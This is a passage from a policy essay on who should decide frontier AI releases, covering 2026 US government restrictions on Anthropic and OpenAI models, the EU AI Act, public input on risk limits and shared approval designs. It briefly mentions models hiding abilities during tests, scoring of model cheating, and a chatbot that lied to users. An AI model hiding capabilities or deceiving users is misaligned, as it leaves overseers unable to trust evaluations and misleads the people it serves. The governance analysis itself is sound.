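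The legal basis is uncertain too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent these letters about chip sales to China, but had never used one this broadly. The article also reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

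On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan lists his reasons from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The promise about future models resembles a licence condition because it gave the department some influence over products it had not yet seen.

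### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was nearly ready for release while Anthropic's models were offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first. An anonymous source told Axios the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

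OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that officials would approve customers one by one. OpenAI's statement does not confirm this, since a company can share names without seeking approval.

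The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases and that any testing was voluntary.

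The evidence for these events varies a good deal in quality:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| 12 June | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's description; a US official confirmed that the order existed |
| 25–26 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's statement; an anonymous source named the offices that made it |
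| Late June | Officials approve GPT-5.6 customers one by one | Press reports |
| 26–30 June | Return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic's announcements, and letters that journalists saw |
| 7 July | "Green light" for GPT-5.6 | One anonymous source; the White House denies it |
| 3 August | Voluntary framework finished | A White House official; the text is unpublished |
| September | Washington wants to test models before Britain does | Press reports |

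### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework Trump ordered in June, but it did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. She also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

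In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models had largely missed the preview. The secrecy gives large companies an advantage even if the rules are fair, because only they can prepare for the review.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records in August and then sued for them. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August report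 that the framework was unclassified. Part of the document may be classified, or the government may have classified it later.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which abilities officials worry about. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. The government used to tell companies what length of encryption key would require a licence, for example, without revealing how it assessed the product. It could similarly tell AI developers which abilities lead to a review and keep the test questions to itself.

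### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because no company could safely refuse a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It describes how a president could secretly abuse such a power, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

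The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to ask for permission, and an executive order alone could not have created such a requirement. But OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted to make, two weeks after the government had effectively taken a rival's models off the market. A request from a government with that power is hard to refuse, so OpenAI came close to needing the government's agreement to launch.

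The critics' account of OpenAI's motives is less certain. Axios' source said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release when Anthropic's models went offline, so it might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. Two cases in one month also don't prove that a lasting system exists. Without the text of the framework, outsiders can't check whether officials still expect companies to wait for their agreement.

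The restrictions had opponents within Trump's own circle. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, wrote that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being pro-innovation and that the country would deviate from this "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Organisations that used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to find and repair security holes, including some in allied countries, lost access to them without warning for 19 days.

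By the autumn the administration had moved towards the lighter, voluntary approach of the White House Accord, but it still had the power to issue another directive like the one in June.

### The government's testers

An agency that reviews models needs people who can test them. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). METR raised commitments worth about seven times that amount in six months. The centre's director lost his job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

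Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. It could also make officials reluctant to report that a model is dangerous when the president wants American companies to move quickly. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when the shuttle programme funded them. The NSA has far more resources than the centre, but it is an intelligence agency and may want to use a model's hacking abilities itself.

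Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' agreement, has about eight times the centre's budget. According to press reports in September, the American government wanted American models tested at home before the institute saw them. There are respectable reasons for such a rule. Each organisation with early access adds to the risk that a model will leak, and a government may want to be the first to know about a new way of attacking its networks.

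A rule like this could still make the testing worse. The British institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If it had to wait for up to 30 days of American testing, a developer in a hurry might release the model before the institute had finished. The public would then depend more on a smaller centre that does not publish its results. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time and sharing any serious finding immediately. The British institute cannot block a release, so its influence depends on seeing a model early enough for the developer to act on its advice.

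### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The developer must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

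The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, far more than California's highest fine for a violation.

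Developers can release a model without the Commission's permission, so this is not approval regulation. The Commission's power is closer to a veto it can use after release, which works reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers but much less well for published weights.

The amount of computation used to train a model is also only a rough guide to its danger. De Mooy notes that it has the advantage of being measurable before training begins, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. They can also improve a model after its main training run with little extra computation. She recommends using a computation threshold only to decide which models officials should examine more closely.

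### How the regimes compare

| | June directive | Limits on GPT-5.6 | US voluntary framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Probably the 2018 export control law | None cited | Executive order that cites no specific statute | Legislation |
| Criteria | Unpublished | Unpublished | Classified | Published duties and a computing threshold |
| Expertise | Unclear | Commerce Department's testing centre | NSA and other agencies | Commission staff and independent experts |
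| Time limit | None; lasted 19 days | None stated; lasted about two weeks | Up to 30 days before partners get access, then unclear | Deadlines for individual requests, none for a whole evaluation |
| Reasons | No specific details, according to Anthropic | General security concerns | Unknown | Required for requests for access |
| Appeal | Very limited | Nothing formal to appeal against | No rights under the order | EU courts |

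The AI Act does best on most of these tests. A developer can read its duties in advance, the Commission must hear a company's side before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. By contrast, US export control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual way of challenging a federal agency in court, so Anthropic had little choice but to negotiate with the official who issued the directive.

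The American directive took Fable 5 off the market within hours, while the Commission would normally have to gather evidence and hear from the company first. If a model were helping criminals break into hospitals, a government would need to act that quickly, but it could still give its reasons and allow an appeal soon afterwards. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create it by law, with a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

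None of the four regimes has a satisfactory time limit. This matters less in Europe because a model can stay on sale during an evaluation. For the United States, De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The government would then have to veto a release to stop it, whereas now developers informally need its agreement. An understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. The law could reduce that risk by allowing a single extension if the agency says which tests it still has to run.

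De Mooy's test also covers who gets early access. By her count, about 100 organisations had it in early August, with no published rules on who qualified. Early access to a model that finds security holes is valuable, and a hospital or small software company without political connections in Washington may need it as much as a large bank does.

The AI Act looks better partly because this comparison sets its written procedures against the US government's actual conduct in June. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and it may turn out to be slow or reluctant to confront large American companies. Its experts could still be wrong about a model, even with a good right of appeal.

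### What Congress could change

Congress has not required developers to get federal approval for a release, and the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation. Several proposals would strengthen the government's role:

- A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require companies to disclose more about their frontier models, undergo independent audits and carry out security tests.
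- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

The Center for American Progress describes two further bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems it raises. The center wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

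The administration is also looking at existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how current liability laws apply to AI. It was created on 4 October and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*). He also said companies now produce new generations of models within weeks.

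That pace is a serious problem for any law that requires officials to approve each release. A temporary power to stop a model would require much less work from them, because they would need to act only when they had evidence of danger. They would need that evidence in time, so Congress would also have to require developers to give government testers early access and report serious incidents. Congress would also have to fund enough testers, because the Commerce Department's centre is too small to keep up with the leading companies.

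## Can the people exposed to the risk set the limit?

A government that restricts a model acts for the people it could harm, but rarely asks them how much risk they would accept. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them. They also thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If they are roughly right, the public has a lot at stake in decisions that other people make.

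### Why consent matters

Consent can make it acceptable to expose someone to a danger when doing so would otherwise wrong her. A surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, but not on one who has refused, even if the odds are the same. The patient knows what she values and can refuse if the risk doesn't seem worth taking. NASA asks astronauts to consent for similar reasons. When a company releases a dangerous model, many of the people it exposes have had no chance to refuse.

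No company could get consent from everyone a frontier model might harm. Criminals could use the model to attack almost any hospital, so the company would have to ask nearly everybody, including children and people in countries where it does no business. Someone would almost certainly refuse. Even if each person independently had a 99.9999% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agreed would be about 37% for a million people and about 0.005% for ten million. The company could not exempt those who refused, as a surgeon can, because releasing the model would put the whole public at risk.

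Requiring everyone's consent would also rule out much of ordinary life, because drivers and power stations put strangers at risk too. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, but that exposure can still be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A pedestrian faces some danger from traffic, for example, but may also need an ambulance. By this standard, releasing a model whose total benefits exceed its total harms could still be wrong if the people exposed get too little in return.

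People who lose a majority vote have not consented to the outcome. But a vote gives the people exposed to the risk an equal say, which they don't have when a company decides.

### Taking turns between analysis and discussion

The National Research Council proposed a way to involve the public in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Its earlier Red Book had distinguished scientific risk assessment from the decision about what to do. The new report warned that good science can still answer the wrong questions if nobody has asked the affected people what worries them. It recommended alternating between analysis, which uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation, in which people discuss the issues and try to persuade each other. In outline, the process works like this:

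1. Officials, experts and affected people discuss what the problem is, which harms matter and which options to consider.
2. Experts analyse those harms and options.
3. The participants discuss the results, including the uncertainties and anything that seems to be missing.
4. Experts do more analysis if the discussion has raised new questions, and the participants discuss it again.
5. Officials receive a summary of the evidence and the disagreements, and make the decision.

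The US Environmental Protection Agency did something similar when it negotiated drinking water rules in 1992 and 1993. Chlorine kills germs in water but also forms by-products that may cause cancer. The water suppliers, health officials and environmental groups in the negotiations saw that a strict limit on by-products could cause more infections by leading suppliers to disinfect less. They lacked the data to compare these dangers, so they agreed that large suppliers should collect more before the agency set its strictest limits.

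Discussion has also changed analysis of AI risks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) dealt with the misuse of dangerous capabilities in their first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. In response to a workshop and other comments, they extended it to harms such as large-scale discrimination. But the participants were specialists from universities, companies, civil society and government, so the discussion did not test what the public would accept.

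### Which decision could the public make?

The public could set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone knows which model it will apply to. For instance, the public could choose between the 1% and 10% limits of the two board members described earlier. This choice requires no secret information, and the public would have time to think about it.

It would be harder for people to weigh benefits against harms, such as faster medical research against a greater danger of cyberattacks. They would need to know how large the benefits are likely to be and who would get them. This comparison is difficult to avoid, because the limit in the threshold formula depends on how bad it is to wrongly release a model compared with wrongly delaying one.

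The public could also decide whether to release a particular model. To do so, they would need to understand the latest test results, the safeguards and what rivals are doing, and decide quickly.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding in advance how much risk a society will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would have to act, but within limits an assembly had helped to set. The same difficulties make an assembly a poor choice for deciding individual releases.

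### What would the limit look like?

In engineering, a risk acceptance criterion is a rule about how much risk is acceptable. In industries with long safety records, it usually combines the severity of a harm with its probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the British nuclear industry as an example. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a common principle is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

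AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack, but the threshold doesn't account for how many people want to carry out an attack or how well society can defend itself. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this makes a particular level of safeguards harder to justify, because the company hasn't tied the safeguards to any concrete harm.

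A public limit would also have to cover more than one release. If companies released 20 models in a year and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. People who thought they had accepted a 1% risk could face a much larger one. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem. They also list the problem of combining different harms, such as deaths and privacy violations, into one judgement.

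There is more agreement that developers should not set the limit alone than about who else should set it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For AI, they say affected members of the public should help define acceptable risk, alongside developers, standards bodies and researchers, and they cite a proposal for panels drawn from several groups. Raman and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds through discussion among several groups.

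Companies have partly accepted that outsiders should help set the limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define intolerable risks with input from trusted actors, who need not include the public. Stelling and colleagues later scored companies' safety frameworks and gave at least one 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

One sensible approach is for the public to choose a limit in terms of harm and for experts to turn it into capability thresholds and tests. The experts' choices would affect how strict the limit was in practice. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and someone has to decide how large that margin should be. The people who chose the limit should therefore see the experts' version and be able to object before it takes effect.

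### Surveys

A survey can reach a representative sample of the public cheaply, but most questions about AI are too vague to produce a limit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to rate AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). A regulator couldn't tell from an average of 5 whether people preferred a limit of 1% or 10%.

Polls are more informative about what people want the government to do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities of likely voters in both main US parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. These results give politicians a reason to set strict limits, but they don't show how strict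 those limits should be.

An Australian survey of 933 people came closer to asking for a number. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
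- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

This is good evidence that Australians want much less risk than many experts think they face. But the aviation standard is hard to turn into a rule for AI, because a passenger's risk on one flight is not comparable with the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions. Many respondents may also have given conflicting answers. If most of the other half would accept the 1% risk, many people demanded aviation's standard but were also willing to take a far greater risk for a large enough benefit. Unlike in a survey, people in a discussion can be asked to reconcile these answers.

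### Assemblies and seats for affected groups

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear from experts and discuss an issue for several days or more. Its members have time to notice conflicts between their views and change their minds. But an assembly is expensive, and the organisers influence the outcome by choosing the questions and experts.

Another option is to give people with a particular stake in the decision a permanent seat on the body that makes it. Around 1990, for example, AIDS activists won places on committees that planned federally funded drug trials in the United States. They had learned enough science to argue with researchers about who should be allowed to join a trial and which drugs patients could take during it.

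People who hold seats can build up expertise and see confidential evidence, which would help with AI. Deciding who should get the seats is harder, because almost anyone could be harmed by a frontier model, whereas patients with a disease are a fairly clear group. Seats may work better for particular dangers. For example, hospitals and small water companies could help set the rules on models' hacking abilities.

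### What the trials changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI system to follow. The participants were chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic's staff removed some statements, combined similar ones and rewrote them for use in training.

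The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. A research model trained on them showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles in tests covering nine social categories, and did about as well at maths and language. The following year Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude models. The participants therefore influenced how a product behaved, but nobody asked them whether to release it.

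More recent trials have covered AI policy as a whole or its use in one sector. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that followed a survey of residents. Edinburgh held a day of discussion among stakeholders, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps* reports that a panel in Brussels on the health of democracy discussed AI along with several other topics. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published the results of public discussions and a call for evidence on AI in healthcare.

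| Trial | Who took part | What they produced | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | Principles for a research model | Anthropic adopted one principle for Claude |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 citizens; 734 people answered the survey | 20 proposals | Advisory |
| Edinburgh, spring 2026 | 99 stakeholders | Recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on AI | Advice to the Scottish and UK governments |
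| British healthcare consultation, 2026 | Public discussion groups; 760 responses to a call for evidence | Two reports | Informs an official commission's advice on new rules |
| EU panel, autumn 2026 | About 150 people chosen by lot | 23 recommendations | Will "inform" the European Commission's work |

The British consultation seems the most likely of these to influence binding rules, because a regulator commissioned it while preparing them. None of the five decided whether a company could release a frontier model, or set a risk limit that a release had to meet.

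### Do ordinary people know enough?

People can reason badly about catastrophic risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide resources among several threats to humanity's survival. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of surviving all the threats is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If one threat has a 90% chance of destroying humanity and another has a 10% chance, we have a 9% chance of surviving both. Taking ten percentage points off the smaller threat raises this to 10%, but taking ten off the larger one raises it to 18%.

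This is a good reason to let experts do such calculations and explain the results, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the limit, which is a value judgement.

The public may not want to make the decision itself, though. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or industry to set safeguards for AI. Rose favours more public involvement, but the survey suggests that many people would rather have a body of independent experts apply a limit set by the public than take part in every decision.

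### Can the public decide without seeing secrets?

Companies and governments need to keep much of the evidence about a particular release secret, so the public cannot debate that evidence openly. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle to setting a limit in advance, because people can discuss how bad an attack on hospitals would be without learning how to carry one out.

Secrecy could still make it impossible to tell whether a release had stayed within the limit. A few members of an assembly, or representatives of affected groups, could get security clearance and check the decision afterwards. They would have to be able to tell the public if a release had exceeded the limit, even if they couldn't explain how they knew.

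### Wording and framing

The wording of a question can change the answer. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% preferred it.

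Arguments about AI have similar effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1,063 people, the way a message presented the risks changed how people responded. Speakers may also have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people who attended one event at Harvard. They may have learned something important, but an assembly's estimate could rise in the same way if it heard only worried speakers.

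James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003) that framing effects disappeared when people had talked with others who had read the opposing argument, but not when everyone had read the same one. Organisers could therefore ask supporters and critics of rapid development to approve the briefing materials together, and could describe each option in terms of both lives saved and lives lost.

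### Who turns up?

The Harvard audience also shows why organisers should not rely on volunteers. Its members put the risk at 50% before the event, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who go to an event about AI destroying humanity are probably more worried than most, though some of the gap may come from differences in the questions and two years of progress in AI.

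Choosing people by lot reduces this problem, though those who accept an invitation may still differ from those who decline. A small assembly can also be unrepresentative by chance. With 40 members, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 15 percentage points either way, so a vote of 22 to 18 is weak evidence of which side most of the public would take. The organisers could check a close result by giving the same arguments to a few thousand people and surveying them.

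AI might make larger discussions affordable, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) considers using AI agents for this. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in public discussion but concedes that AI has worked only in carefully designed settings and not yet reliably across real uses. An AI system could summarise thousands of comments, but an agent that predicts what someone would say cannot accept a risk on that person's behalf. AI companies would also have a conflict of interest if their models summarised the public's views on how strictly to regulate those companies.

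### Consultation without power

The most serious objection to the existing trials is that the organisers could ignore the results. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that consultation without a transfer of power lets officials claim they have considered everyone's views while changing nothing. An AI company could use a well-run assembly to make its own decision look more legitimate.

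In France, President Emmanuel Macron publicly promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lot. But he rejected some, the government weakened others, and in 2021 the members gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Its recommendation was not binding either, but it led parliament to hold a binding referendum, and 66% of voters approved the proposed change in 2018.

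The public could influence AI without deciding on each release. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, and the federal government would buy only models that followed one of them. The government could enforce a risk limit in the same way, although this would have little effect on a company that didn't need government contracts.

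A binding limit also needs someone who can enforce it. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wants the government to ban some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems, and to settle the details after a public consultation. But according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the committee found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of those that pose an unacceptable risk. Until regulators have these powers, a company could ignore even a limit that most of the public had agreed on.

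## How can one decision be divided among several parties?

A limit on acceptable risk has no effect until someone checks a model against it and can hold the model back. A developer and outsiders could share this work in many ways, but they would always need to settle who starts the process, who can stop a release, who can overrule whom, and what happens if they disagree or run out of time. Here are four possible designs:

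| Design | Who starts? | Who can stop the release? | Who can override? | What happens at deadlock or deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside limit | The developer compares its model with a limit that outsiders chose | Only the developer, though outsiders can punish it afterwards | Whoever chose the limit can change it | There is no deadlock, because the developer decides alone |
| Safety case | The developer submits an argument that the release is safe enough | An outside body, by rejecting the argument | A court or appeal panel | The release waits |
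| Two keys | Either party proposes the release | Either party | Nobody, unless the parties have chosen a tie-breaker | The release waits |
| Temporary suspension | The developer gives notice of the release | An outsider, for a fixed time | An appeal panel can end or extend the suspension | The release goes ahead when the time runs out |

As far as the leading AI companies have announced, none of them fully follows any of these designs with an outside body.

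### An outside limit

The first design is the quickest. A public authority or an assembly chooses the limit once, and each developer applies it without asking for permission. People without technical training can help choose the limit, because they don't have to understand any particular model.

Its weakness is that the developer also estimates the risk. If a company estimates its model's risk at 3% and the limit is 1%, it has a strong incentive to look for a method that gives 0.9%, and it may find one. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored cheating. Independent evaluators could estimate the risk instead, using a method they had published beforehand.

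Punishment also comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and how it controls the danger, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation. The operator can't defend itself by saying that it followed an official checklist.

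This suits AI fairly well, because nobody has a reliable list of what makes a frontier model safe. Suppose a developer claims that offering a model through an API leaves less than a 1% chance of serious harm. It might need to show that:

1. It tested for the abilities that matter.
2. The model did not hide any of those abilities during the tests.
3. The safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests.
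4. Staff would notice and stop an attack that got through.

If the conclusion depends on all four claims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each independently of the others, they should be only about 81% confident in the whole argument (0.95⁴). The outside body can send back an argument that has a gap, even if nobody has shown the model is dangerous.

The reviewers' job is mostly technical if someone else has already set the 1% limit. Otherwise they have to make the value judgement too.

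A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet not long before, and another company had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer that has announced a launch date may just as easily argue for a conclusion it has already reached. Reviewers could guard against this by paying someone to argue from the same evidence that the model is too dangerous to release.

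### Two keys

A body that reviews a safety case can reject it only for failing to meet a standard. Under a two-key arrangement, each party judges the whole release for itself and can refuse for any reason. NASA uses a version of this for crewed flights, where its technical authorities must concur and the crew must consent.

In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed his future co-founder Elon Musk to suggest a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releases, according to TechYes. He proposed that he and Musk be its first two members. The email later became a trial exhibit.

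OpenAI later set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff then wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own products.

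Microsoft did not say in the statement how the board voted or what happened if the companies disagreed, so it is unclear whether each company really had a veto. The occasions when people bypassed the board are better documented.

One of these was a test in India. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation, which found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users there in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. In February 2023 it had told Semafor that its Indian chat tests, which began in 2020, were based on "earlier models".

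OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to the investigation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked board member Tasha McCauley after a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it.

The test itself may have done little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that the model posed no significant risk, but that the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", AIChief reported. She has a point, because a company that skips reviews when the danger is small gets used to skipping them.

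*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed him, she said no. This is one person's testimony in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns a rival company, but she gave it under oath.

In both accounts, someone treated the second party's approval as optional. Microsoft could run the Indian test without the board's approval because it already had the model. A real two-key system has to make it physically difficult for one party to act alone. The US Air Force does this with nuclear weapons by putting the two keys too far apart for one officer to turn both. An AI developer could similarly program its servers not to offer a new model to customers until both parties had entered a code.

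The second party also needs different interests from the first. Both Microsoft and OpenAI stood to gain from an early launch. OpenAI did warn Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing too quickly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by TechYes, but Microsoft went ahead. The warning was only advice, and it is unclear what part the joint board played in the decision to launch. Within days of the launch in February 2023, users found that the chatbot could insult and lie to them.

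### A suspension that runs out

US merger law already uses something like the fourth design. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they must go to court to block the merger. Most mergers go through unchallenged, and the companies know roughly how long the wait will be.

A suspension harms a developer much less than a permanent veto does, so developers might be more willing to accept it. But they could use up the suspension period by handing over records late, and an outsider could suspend the same model repeatedly. The period should therefore start only when the evaluators have the evidence they need, and a second suspension should require new evidence.

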